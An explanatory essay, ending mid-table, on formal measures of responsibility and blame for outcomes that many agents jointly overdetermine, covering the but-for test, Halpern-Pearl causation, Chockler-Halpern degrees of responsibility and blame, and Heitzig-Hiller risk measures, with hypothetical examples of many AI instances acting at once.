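# Degrees of responsibility for outcomes that many agents jointly overdetermine

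## Outcomes that have more causes than they needed

An outcome is overdetermined when it has more causes than it needed, so that it would have happened without any one of them. Suppose eleven people vote under majority rule and all eleven choose Mr. B over Mr. G. Mr. B needed only six votes and would still have won, 10 to 1, if any one voter had switched sides. No single voter made a difference to the result, yet the voters, and nobody else, decided it together. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern compare this election with a 6–5 win, in which Mr. B needed all six of his votes. They think each voter in the 11–0 election is less responsible for the victory than each winning voter in the 6–5 election, but still responsible to some degree.

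Philosophers, legal theorists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to quantify each agent's degree of responsibility. The question matters wherever many people together produce an outcome and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. It also arises for AI systems that run in thousands of copies at once. Most of the proposals start from the failure of one simple test.

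### The but-for test

An act passes the but-for test if, with everything else unchanged, the outcome would not have happened without it. Such an act is a but-for cause, or decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test is appealing because when people explain an event or blame someone for it, they usually care whether that person's act changed what happened.

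The but-for test works in most cases, and when it fails, it usually counts too many things as causes. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021), a UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt point out that if a ship sinks with its cargo, the owner would not have lost the cargo but for the decision to build the ship. Lawyers deal with these false positives by asking how close or how substantial the cause was. False negatives, where the test rejects a real cause, are rarer but harder to correct, because lawyers ask those further questions only about causes that have passed the test.

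Two assassins fire at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither shot is decisive, because the victim would have died without it. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees 2009) adds a case in which three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes two people, and all three lift. No walker's effort is decisive, and no walker could lift the trunk alone. If the test for causation also counted any act that was sufficient by itself, it would include both assassins' shots but still miss all three walkers' efforts.

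The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 instances of one AI agent, meaning running copies that can act separately, and all of them send requests to a small server at the same moment. The server fails, though five instances would have been enough to bring it down. Without any one of them, the other 9,999 would still have caused the failure, so under the test no single instance counts as a cause. The number is realistic. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group of agents that solved this famous problem about fluid motion had roughly 10,000 members running at once. Those agents coordinated their work and exchanged millions of messages, so the example is evidence that agents can run at this scale, but not that their actions would be redundant.

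The Supreme Court case concerned policies that insured businesses against losses from a disease occurring within a set distance, often 25 miles, of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same Covid-19 restrictions in March 2020 even if the circle around a given business had been free of the disease. That was probably true of any such circle, though about twenty of them would more or less cover England. By the insurers' reasoning, the cases in each circle did not cause the restrictions, and so neither did the cases in all the circles together. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt rejected this argument. They compared the situation to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough, and called it an "absurd conclusion" that nobody's actions destroyed the bus.

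The legal philosopher John Gardner, in an essay also titled *Causation in the Law*, rejects this conclusion because, if the test rules out every candidate, we have to regard the outcome as caused by nobody and nothing. The philosopher J. L. Mackie tried to avoid this problem by applying the test to the acts as a group. The victim would have lived if neither assassin had fired, so the two shots together are the cause. Gardner objects that people who act independently, perhaps without knowing of each other, do nothing together, and that a philosopher cannot pretend they do in order to save a definition. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, also focuses on the individual acts, arguing that when two rocks break a window at once, each throw is a cause in its own right.

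There is less agreement when each contribution is very small. The legal scholar Richard Wright imagines a flood made by a million people who each pour in a teaspoon of water. He argues that if no teaspoon contributed, the flood would have no cause, and that people are reluctant to call a teaspoon a cause because they do not want to hold the person who poured it liable. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who quote Wright, do not accept that this is purely a question of fact. They think that whether one event among very many counts as a cause depends on the context, and that in an insurance dispute it depends on what the parties agreed to cover.

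### Preemption

The but-for test also fails in cases that only look like overdetermination. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not decisive, even though it broke the bottle. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause brings about the outcome before a backup cause can.

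The two assassins are on a par, since both bullets took effect, but Suzy and Billy are not. The but-for test gives the same result for all four because it depends only on whether the outcome would have happened without the act, not on how it came about. Courts distinguish the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold both culpable parties liable when each of two acts was sufficient, and they also impose liability when any two of three acts would have been enough, as with the walkers. In preemption, they hold the first party liable but not the one whose act never took effect. The server example could be either kind of case. If five instances bring it down at noon and the other 9,995 send their requests at one o'clock, the latecomers are like Billy.

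### Structural causal models

Several of the measures need a precise way to compute what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A structural causal model provides this with a set of variables and equations that state how each depends on the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces the idea with a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns; otherwise each is 0. If either source of fire is enough, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language, so the right side determines the left, not the reverse. Factors outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, determine the values of L and MD.

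To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for MD with MD = 0, leaves the other equations alone, and solves again. If lightning struck and the arsonist also dropped a match, FF in the first model is still max(1, 0) = 1, so the forest burns anyway. In the second model, FF becomes min(1, 0) = 0, so the match was decisive. Modeling the 11–0 election takes twelve variables, one for each vote and one for the winner.

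Whether a causal model distinguishes preemption from overdetermination depends on its variables. Chockler and Halpern first describe the rock-throwing with three: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters, which it does if at least one of them throws. Suzy and Billy are interchangeable in this model, which would be the same if both rocks had struck together. Chockler and Halpern therefore add two variables, one for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. When both throw, only Suzy's rock hits, so the model now represents preemption differently from overdetermination.

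An act can therefore be a cause in one model and not in another. Halpern counts this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better, which is what people in court tend to argue about anyway. In *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, Fischer reports broad agreement that the models are a powerful tool for representing what caused what, but no agreement on how to define a cause within them.

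### Contribution, responsibility and liability

Moral responsibility depends on more than an act's causal contribution to an outcome. Chockler and Halpern call their measure a "degree of responsibility", but they deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives that were open. In their example, President Truman was without question partly responsible, in this sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Judging whether he acted wrongly requires looking at what else he could have done and what would have followed.

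Legal liability is a third concept, the duty to pay or undergo punishment. A person can be liable without having causally contributed to the outcome, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. Liability also need not be proportional to contribution. Gardner notes that under the default rule of the common law, everyone who made a substantial contribution is liable for all the damages, however many others contributed.

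### Degrees and shares

A number assigned to an agent can also be either a degree or a share of responsibility. A degree expresses how close the agent's act was to being decisive, and the degrees of several agents need not add up to any particular total. A share is a portion of a fixed whole, so all the agents' shares add up to one.

Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility as a degree, which gets smaller the more other acts would have to change before the act in question became decisive. The degree is 1 for each winning voter in the 6–5 election and 1/6 for each voter in the 11–0 election, where the eleven degrees add up to nearly two. Dividing the victory equally instead gives each winning voter a share of 1/6 in the first election and 1/11 in the second. (The figure 1/6 appears under both methods because a bare majority of eleven is six; with seven voters, both figures would be 1/4.)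 Both methods give a winning voter less in the unanimous election, but the degree is a sixth of what it was in the 6–5 election, while the share is a little over half.

Shares also have to trade off against each other, so one agent's share can grow only if the others' shrink, whereas degrees need not work this way. Gardner doubts that causal contribution is limited like this, since a gunman who kills for pay seems to contribute just as much to the death as he would have if nobody had hired him. Lawyers may be tempted to think otherwise because damages are finite, which gives a defendant every reason to accuse others. Braham and van Hees do want shares, because shares allow comparisons between people. They derive them from a different test of causation, the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. But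 they apply the fixed total only to causation, and allow that someone with a partial share of the cause may carry the full moral responsibility.

### The threshold case

Most of the examples so far have the same structure. Some number n of agents act, and the outcome occurs if at least T of them do. The difference n − T is the surplus. In the simplest version, which makes the measures easy to compare, every act counts equally and all take effect at the same time, so that none preempts another. As a structural causal model, this needs a variable for each agent, A₁ to Aₙ, with the value 1 if the agent acts and 0 if not, and one variable E for the outcome, with the equation

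E = 1 if A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ ≥ T, and E = 0 otherwise.

When all n agents act, the sum of their variables is n. Applying the but-for test to one agent means setting that agent's variable to 0, which lowers the sum to n − 1. The outcome still occurs if n − 1 is at least the threshold T, so an act is decisive only if there is no surplus (T = n).

For the AI instances, let n be 10,000. If T = 1, any one instance could have caused the outcome alone, as when all of them publish the same secret file at once. If T = 5,001, the outcome requires a bare majority, as in a vote among the instances. If T = 10,000, every instance is needed, as when each supplies one piece of a key that is useless unless complete.

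| Case | n | T | Surplus | But-for result for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two assassins | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three walkers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The 11–0 vote | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Instances, any one enough | 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Instances, majority needed | 10,000 | 5,001 | 4,999 | 0 |
| Instances, all needed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |

The last three results, summed over all the instances, come to 0, 0 and 10,000, so they are not shares. They are not much use as degrees either, because an instance gets 0 whether the surplus is 9,999, 4,999 or one. If all 10,000 instances are needed and an unneeded one joins them, each of the original 10,000 drops from 1 to 0, and the added instance also gets 0.

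## Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's 2004 measure depends on how many other acts would have to change before an agent's own act became decisive. The changes need limits, because otherwise almost any act could be made decisive, including Billy's throw at the bottle that Suzy broke. They take these limits from a definition of causation that Halpern had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

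### The Halpern-Pearl definition of cause

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test and apply it under a contingency, which is a hypothetical setting of some of the other variables. Neither assassin's shot was decisive as things stood, but each would have been if the other assassin had not fired. Under their definition, that is enough to make each shot a cause.

To state this exactly, let M be a structural causal model and u the outside factors that determine what everyone actually did. X = x is the act (for instance A₁ = 1) and φ is the outcome. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the model under those factors, and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] φ means that φ would be true if X had the value x′ instead. The sign ¬ stands for "not" and ∧ for "and". In the 2001 version of the definition, which Chockler and Halpern used, X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

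- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The act and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is a way to divide the model's variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ. Under the contingency W = w′, changing the act prevents the outcome.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the values those variables actually had. Under the same contingency, the unchanged act still produces the outcome, even if some variables in Z go back to their actual values.
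- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

AC3 rules out "Suzy threw and sneezed" as a cause when the throw alone was enough. AC2 is the most important condition. For the three walkers, any two of whom could have lifted the tree trunk, let W contain only the third walker's effort. If the third walker had not lifted, the trunk would have stayed down without the first walker's effort, as AC2(a) requires, and risen with it, as AC2(b) requires. The first walker's effort is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so are the other two walkers' efforts.

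Billy's throw meets condition (a) but fails (b), so it is not a cause. It meets (a) because, if Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered with his throw and stayed whole without it. But (b) requires that the bottle still shatter when the variable for whether Billy's rock hits is reset to its actual value, 0. With no throw from Suzy and no hit from Billy, the bottle stays whole.

Halpern and Pearl tightened (b) in 2005 because of a counterexample in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots and kills a prisoner with another gun. The 2001 version counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version requires the outcome to occur under every part of the contingency as well as the whole. If C had not shot and nothing else had changed, the prisoner would have lived, so A's loading the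 gun no longer counts as a cause.

### From causes to degrees

An act that is a cause has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must change from their actual values for AC2 to hold. A decisive act needs no such changes, so its degree is 1. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch to Mr. G before any given vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, 500 others have to switch, so each voter's degree is 1/501. In the 6–5 election, each vote for Mr. B is already decisive, so the six who cast them have degree 1. The five who voted for Mr. G have degree 0 because they did not cause Mr. B's victory.

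The same reasoning gives a formula for the threshold case, with n agents and a threshold of T. Suppose k of the other agents had not acted. With the agent in question, n − k acts remain, and without that agent n − k − 1 remain. The agent is decisive if the larger number reaches the threshold and the smaller one does not:

n − k ≥ T and n − k − 1 < T.

The only whole number that satisfies both is k = n − T, which is the surplus. Condition (b) also holds, since putting any of the absent agents back can only help the total reach T. Each agent's degree of responsibility is therefore

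1/(n − T + 1).

Each of the 10,000 AI instances has a degree of responsibility of 1/10,000 if any one is enough to cause the outcome, 1/5,000 if the outcome needs a majority of 5,001, and 1 if it needs all of them.

| Case | Surplus | Degree for each agent | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assassins | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three walkers | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| The 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | about 1.8 |
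| Instances, any one enough | 9,999 | 1/10,000 | 1 |
| Instances, majority needed | 4,999 | 1/5,000 | 2 |
| Instances, all needed | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |

The degrees add up to n/(n − T + 1), which equals 1 only when T is 1. They are therefore not shares of a whole, and the two assassins' halves add up to 1 only because either shot was enough. Halpern warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it always lies between 0 and 1.

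The degree also changes less abruptly than the but-for result. If 10,000 instances were all needed and one more joins, each instance's degree falls only from 1 to 1/2. A second extra instance lowers it to 1/3, and each further one lowers it by less.

### Causes as sets of acts

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised the definition again. A contingency may no longer give other variables values they did not have. It may only hold some of them at their actual values while the suspected cause changes. AC2 then shrinks to a single condition, where w stands for the actual values of W:

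(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

Condition (b) becomes unnecessary, because restoring the act while W has its actual values simply gives back what happened.

Under the modified definition, neither assassin's shot is a cause by itself, because the victim would still die without it if the other shot kept its actual value. But X can stand for several acts, so the two shots together are the cause, and each is part of it. Mackie's proposal to test the acts as a group gives the same result, but here each act can still have its own degree of responsibility. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under this definition.

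In the threshold case, a cause is any set of n − T + 1 acts. Removing that many leaves T − 1, one too few for the outcome, while removing fewer leaves the outcome in place. In a 17–2 vote, where ten votes make a majority, any eight of the seventeen winning votes form a cause. When nothing has to be held fixed, an act's degree of responsibility is one over the size of the smallest cause that contains it. This is again 1/(n − T + 1), so the change of definition does not affect the numbers in the table.

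The choice of definition does affect other cases. Halpern discusses a problem that Jonathan Livengood found in the earlier versions. Suppose the 17–2 election has a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, one of B's supporters could have forced a tie by voting for C too. Under the earlier definitions, B's two supporters are therefore causes of A's victory, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/9, only slightly less than the 1/8 for each person who voted for A. Under the modified definition, their degree is 0.

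Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, give the degree under the modified definition as 1/k, where k is the number of acts in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed. They extend this to agents, so that an agent who controls m of the acts in the cause has degree m/k, or the highest such value if there are several causes. In their example, a road upgrade fails because one contractor is unwilling to do two of the tasks and another is unwilling to do a third. The second contractor's degree is 1/3, and the same rule gives the first contractor 2/3.

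Counting by agent avoids the implication that firing extra bullets makes a killer less responsible. Suppose one gunman fires three bullets, each enough to kill. Each shot has degree 1/3, but the gunman controls all three acts in the cause and so has degree 3/3. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) generalize this to agents that act repeatedly over time. They require that an agent not be able to lower its degree by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change to avert the outcome.

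### How the degree depends on the model

Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2 or 1, depending on the model of the rock-throwing. In the simpler model, which has three variables, her throw becomes decisive only if Billy does not throw. This requires one change, so she and Billy each have degree of responsibility 1/2.

The model with five variables also represents whose rock hits. In the contingency where Billy throws but his rock does not hit, which is what actually happened, the bottle would have stayed whole if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw is therefore decisive without any change to the actual values, and her degree is 1. But if Suzy does not throw, this contingency requires Billy to miss, and the story describes his aim as perfect. Chockler and Halpern therefore consider a variant that admits only reasonable settings. Billy then has to refrain from throwing, and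 Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. They think this captures a significant intuition, presumably that a second thrower who stood ready should reduce Suzy's responsibility.

| Model and rule | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Three variables | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Five variables, any setting allowed | 1 | 0 |
| Five variables, Billy may not miss | 1/2 | 0 |
| Five variables, modified definition | 1/2 | 0 |

Suzy gets 1/2 in the last row for a different reason. Her throw is a cause by itself, but showing this requires holding Billy's miss fixed, and Alechina and colleagues count that fixed variable along with her throw.

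The difference is much larger for the server that five requests can bring down. If all 10,000 instances send requests at once, each has a degree of 1/9,996. Now suppose five send them at noon and the rest an hour later, and the model has a variable for whether the late requests take effect. If contingencies may hold that variable at 0, each of the first five has a degree of 1 and each of the others has a degree of 0.

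In these cases the extra variables record something that happened, but they can also record what the modeler cares about. Halpern's 2015 paper returns to the forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match could each have started. With the equation FF = max(L, MD), each has degree 1/2. Suppose the modeler adds a variable for "the match was dropped and lightning did not strike", and lets the forest burn if either this variable or L is 1. The forest burns in the same circumstances as before, but the new equations have the same structure as the rock-throwing example, with the lightning in Suzy's place, and the match now has degree 0. Halpern considers this desirable, since someone who adds only that variable wants to know whether the fire was due to lightning. It also means that two people who agree about every fact of the fire can assign the arsonist different degrees, one 1/2 and the other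 0.

The range of values a variable can take also affects the degree of responsibility. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The larger polluter is decisive and has degree 1. Under the earlier definitions, the smaller polluter's degree depends on what the larger one could have done. If the larger company could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, the smaller company's 60 kilograms could never have made a difference, so its degree is 0. If the larger company could have dumped 50 kilograms, one change is enough to make the smaller company decisive, so its degree is 1/2. It seems strange that the smaller company's responsibility should depend on whether the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount, and Halpern admits that the right answer is unclear.

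Another difficulty arises when agents respond to one another. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Every version of the definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because if the poison is held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote. Under the 2001 version, the antidote's degree of responsibility is 1, although the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

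Halpern's remedy is to exclude contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, such as one in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote that prompted it. He concedes that a modeler who can choose what counts as normal can defeat any causal claim. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead build into the definition the conditions under which each agent chooses its actions. They compared definitions in simulations of the card game Goofspiel and corrected for violations of their two formal requirements. The maximum total change in the agents' degrees ranged from 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method of assigning responsibility. The choice of definition can therefore greatly affect the degrees assigned to agents that adapt to each other.

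### Computing the degree

For each of n agents, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of other agents whose acts might change, and k is the size of the smallest set whose change would make the outcome depend on that agent's act. Chockler and Halpern find k by repeatedly asking whether the degree of responsibility is at least some value. Each answer halves the remaining range, so a model with 10,000 acts takes about 14 questions.

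Computing the degree of responsibility can require answering very hard questions. In binary models, where every variable has only two values, these questions belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman (2003), in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, prove that computing the degree in these models is as hard as any problem that a logarithmic number of NP questions can settle. In general models, the questions belong to Σ₂ᴾ, a class one level higher, where even checking a proposed solution may require a search. Chockler and Halpern prove the corresponding result for general models.

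Both results apply to the 2001 definition. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) shows that under the 2005 version, computing the degree is no longer easier for binary models than for general ones. Under Halpern's modified definition, deciding whether a single act is a cause is easier, though NP-complete. But an overdetermining act is usually only part of a cause, so computing its degree also requires finding the rest of that cause. Alechina and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act's degree is at least 1/k is still Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

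Computing the degree in the threshold case takes only a subtraction because the case is symmetric. The case is also monotone, meaning that an additional act can never prevent the outcome, but monotonicity alone doesn't make the degree easy to compute. Alechina and colleagues show that in monotone models a computer can quickly find some cause. It starts with the set of all the acts and goes through them one at a time, removing each act unless the set would no longer be a cause without it. But the resulting set may not be the smallest, or may not include the act of the agent of interest, and deciding whether that agent's degree is at least 1/k remains NP-complete.

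When every act counts equally, all the sets have the same size, and only the number of changes matters. The difficulty returns when acts count unequally. Suppose one agent contributes 1 unit toward the threshold and the others contribute different, larger whole numbers. The small contributor becomes decisive only if the contributions removed add up to exactly the surplus. Finding contributions with a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Degrees of responsibility are therefore far easier to compute for ten thousand identical instances than for a few hundred agents whose effects all differ.

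### Use in program verification

Engineers use model checking to verify that a hardware or software design meets a specification in every possible run. When a design passes, they still want to know which parts of it mattered, because it may have passed only because the specification was too weak. They usually check this by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the design still passes. This is the but-for test, and it fails in the same way when parts are redundant.

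*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) gives an example in which a system must eventually grant every request. In one run, a single request is followed by three grants. Removing any one grant leaves the specification satisfied, so none of them counts as relevant under the usual check. But each grant becomes decisive if the other two are absent, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If engineers want only the earliest grant to count, they have to add variables for the order of the grants, as in the model of Suzy and Billy.

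Chockler and Halpern point out that many states with a low degree of responsibility may indicate an incomplete specification or a system with superfluous parts. They may also reflect deliberate protection against failure. If three states each satisfy a requirement and have the degree 1/3, the system can survive any two failing at once. In the threshold case, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of failures the system can tolerate. A service with eleven servers that needs six of them can lose any five, so each server has the degree 1/6. Designers who want a fault-tolerant system should make sure that no component has a high degree.

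Computing all the degrees is intractable for all but very small systems, according to Chockler. Finding only the elements whose degree exceeds a chosen minimum is manageable for real systems. Engineers have also ranked causes by degree to decide which inputs of a circuit to examine. A widely used tool in IBM's RuleBase platform marks the causes of a failed check with red dots but does not compute their degrees. It approximates the causes to stay fast enough for interactive use.

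### Degree of criticality

Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A person who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, because each of these votes was decisive. But a winning voter in the larger election could reasonably object that 99 other people voted the same way. The threshold formula depends on n and T only through their difference, so the number of people who acted together has no effect as long as the surplus stays the same. An AI instance that acts alone gets 1, and so does each of 10,000 instances that were all needed. At the time, Halpern was working with the economist Itzhak Gilboa on a definition based on the Shapley value to distinguish such cases.

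The formula 1/(k + 1) is also just one way to convert a number of changes into a degree. Halpern admits that the definition is naive and mentions 1/2ᵏ as an alternative that sometimes seems closer to intuition. Under that formula, a decisive vote would still have degree 1, but each vote in the 11–0 election would drop from 1/6 to 1/32. If any one of 10,000 instances was enough, each would get 1/2⁹⁹⁹⁹, which is practically zero. The definition of cause does not determine which formula is right, but experiments can test which better matches people's judgments.

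Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the degree ignores how many causes an agent takes part in. Under the modified definition, the two assassins' shots form a single cause. The three walkers form three causes, one for each pair, so every walker belongs to two. Each assassin and each walker nevertheless gets 1/2, because the degree depends only on the size of the smallest set.

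## Measures based on what the agent knew or risked

Whether an act was decisive can depend on facts the agent could not have known. For example, two marksmen may fire at a prisoner when one of them unknowingly has blanks in his rifle. Both make the same choice on the same information, but only the one with live ammunition has any degree of responsibility for the death. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second measure, the degree of blame, which depends on what the agent expected. Later measures depend on what the agent risked.

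### Degree of blame

An agent can be unsure about the facts, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure, and about how the world works, such as whether a drug harms people who do. In a structural causal model, the outside factors u settle the facts and the equations of M describe how the world works. A pair (M, u) is therefore one situation that the agent considers possible. Let K be the set of these situations and Pr(M, u) the probability the agent gives to each before acting. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over K, weighted by these probabilities:

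degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u),

where dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility the act would have for the outcome in that situation.

Suppose ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but no marksman knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman believed there was a 1/10 chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets was instead certain of having blanks, that marksman has responsibility 1 but blame 0. The values are reversed for a marksman with blanks who was certain of having live bullets.

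The same average can cover both overdetermination and preemption. Before throwing at the bottle, Suzy thinks four situations equally likely:

| Situation | Suzy's degree of responsibility | The same, if Billy may not miss |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit at once | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both throw and Suzy's rock hits first | 1 | 1/2 |
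| Billy does not throw | 1 | 1 |
| Average (degree of blame) | 5/8 | 1/2 |

Her blame is 5/8, or 1/2 if the model rules out contingencies in which Billy, who has perfect aim, misses. Any disagreement about how to model the throws therefore leads to disagreement about blame as well as responsibility.

Computing blame requires a degree of responsibility for every situation in K, and a computer can calculate these in parallel because they do not depend on each other. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues find that binary models make computing blame easier only under the 2001 definition of cause, as is also true of computing the degree of responsibility.

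### Which beliefs count

A doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor had never heard of this side effect, so the degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed. A lawyer could argue that the side effect is well documented, and that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to what the doctor should have believed. Blame can also be measured relative to what the doctor knows afterwards, when the death has made it more likely that the drug was harmful. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these three states of knowledge as relevant.

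In an example of blame after the event, Joe sprays insecticide on a cornfield, which raises his neighbor Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before anyone falls ill the spraying has an expected cost of $30. Glenn then catches a cold. Of every three people in his position who catch one, two would have caught it anyway and one caught it because of the spray, so Joe's degree of blame is now 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

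The degree of blame does not take into account how hard it would have been to act differently, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later defined a degree of blameworthiness that does. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) explains that they add a utility function to the agent's beliefs and compare the act with an alternative, including how burdensome the alternative would have been. Friedenberg and Halpern extended this to groups, using the Shapley value to divide a group's blameworthiness among its members. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) objects that such frameworks still leave out what an agent should be expected to know.

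### When the agent does not know how many others will act

Suppose any one of 10,000 AI instances can cause an outcome alone (T = 1). One instance thinks it equally likely that none of the other 9,999 will act and that all of them will. Its act would have degree of responsibility 1 if none of the others acted and 1/10,000 if they all did, so its degree of blame is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10,000 = 0.50005.

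If all the others do act, its degree of responsibility turns out to be 1/10,000, about 5,000 times smaller than its blame.

The blame depends heavily on whether the instance expects the others to act together. Suppose it instead expects each of them to act independently with probability q. If j others act, its degree of responsibility is 1/(j + 1), and the average of this over all possible values of j is

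(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / (nq).

With n = 10,000 and q = 1/2, this is about 0.0002. Under both beliefs, the instance gives each of the others an even chance of acting, but the all-or-nothing belief produces about 2,500 times as much blame.

Better information can also lower the blame. If the instance could have learned from a log that all the others were about to act, its blame relative to what it should have believed is only 1/10,000. Ignorance increases the blame here, although it excused the doctor, and an agent can reduce its blame by being confident that many others will do the same thing. This is a strange excuse for taking part in something harmful. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law rejects the similar excuse that others also caused the injury.

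### Leaving out the probabilities of other people's choices

Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, call this kind of excuse "dodging" and try to rule it out. Because they regard other agents as having free will, they conclude that no one can justify a choice by a belief about what others will probably do. Such beliefs may affect how responsible people feel, but not how responsible an ideal judge should find them.

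A tree represents the situation, branching wherever someone makes a choice or something uncertain happens. It includes the probabilities of chance events where these are known. For other agents' choices, and for facts whose probability nobody can estimate, it lists only the possibilities. It also records which points an agent cannot tell apart.

Let v be the point at which an agent chooses and v′ the point immediately after the choice. A strategy σ is a plan for the agent's own choices from then on. A scenario ζ specifies everything else that has no assigned probability, including what the other agents do. Together, σ and ζ determine the likelihood ℓ of the bad outcome. Heitzig and Hiller start with a benchmark and then propose four measures of responsibility. If an agent makes several choices, they add up the values for each choice.

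**Strict causation.** The benchmark is 1 if the bad outcome was not yet certain at v and became certain at v′, and 0 otherwise.

**Raised guaranteed likelihood.** The guaranteed likelihood γ is how likely the bad outcome remains even if the agent and everyone else do whatever is best from then on. Responsibility is the amount by which the choice raises it:

γ(v) = min over σ of (min over ζ of ℓ), and responsibility = γ(v′) − γ(v).

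**Raised worst-case likelihood.** The agent now assumes that everyone else will do their worst, and picks the strategy that limits the damage. Responsibility is the amount by which the choice raises the lowest worst-case likelihood the agent could have achieved:

μ(v) = min over σ of (max over ζ of ℓ), and responsibility = μ(v′) − μ(v).

**Risk taken.** This measure considers each scenario separately. In scenario ζ, the best the agent can do is ω(v, ζ) = min over σ of ℓ. A choice falls short in that scenario if it makes this best result worse, and the risk is the largest shortfall in any scenario:

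risk = max over ζ of [ω(v′, ζ) − ω(v, ζ)].

**Negligence.** Sometimes every option carries some risk. Negligence is the risk of the chosen option minus the risk of the least risky one.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, a follow-up paper by Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), gives an example that shows how much these measures can differ. A self-driving car approaches a deer. If the car swerves, it crashes with a known probability, say 10 percent. If it keeps going, it crashes only if the deer stays where it is, and the probability of that is unknown.

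| Measure | Swerving | Keeping going |
|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | 0 | 0 |
| Raised guaranteed likelihood | 0.1 | 0 |
| Raised worst-case likelihood | 0 | 0.9 |
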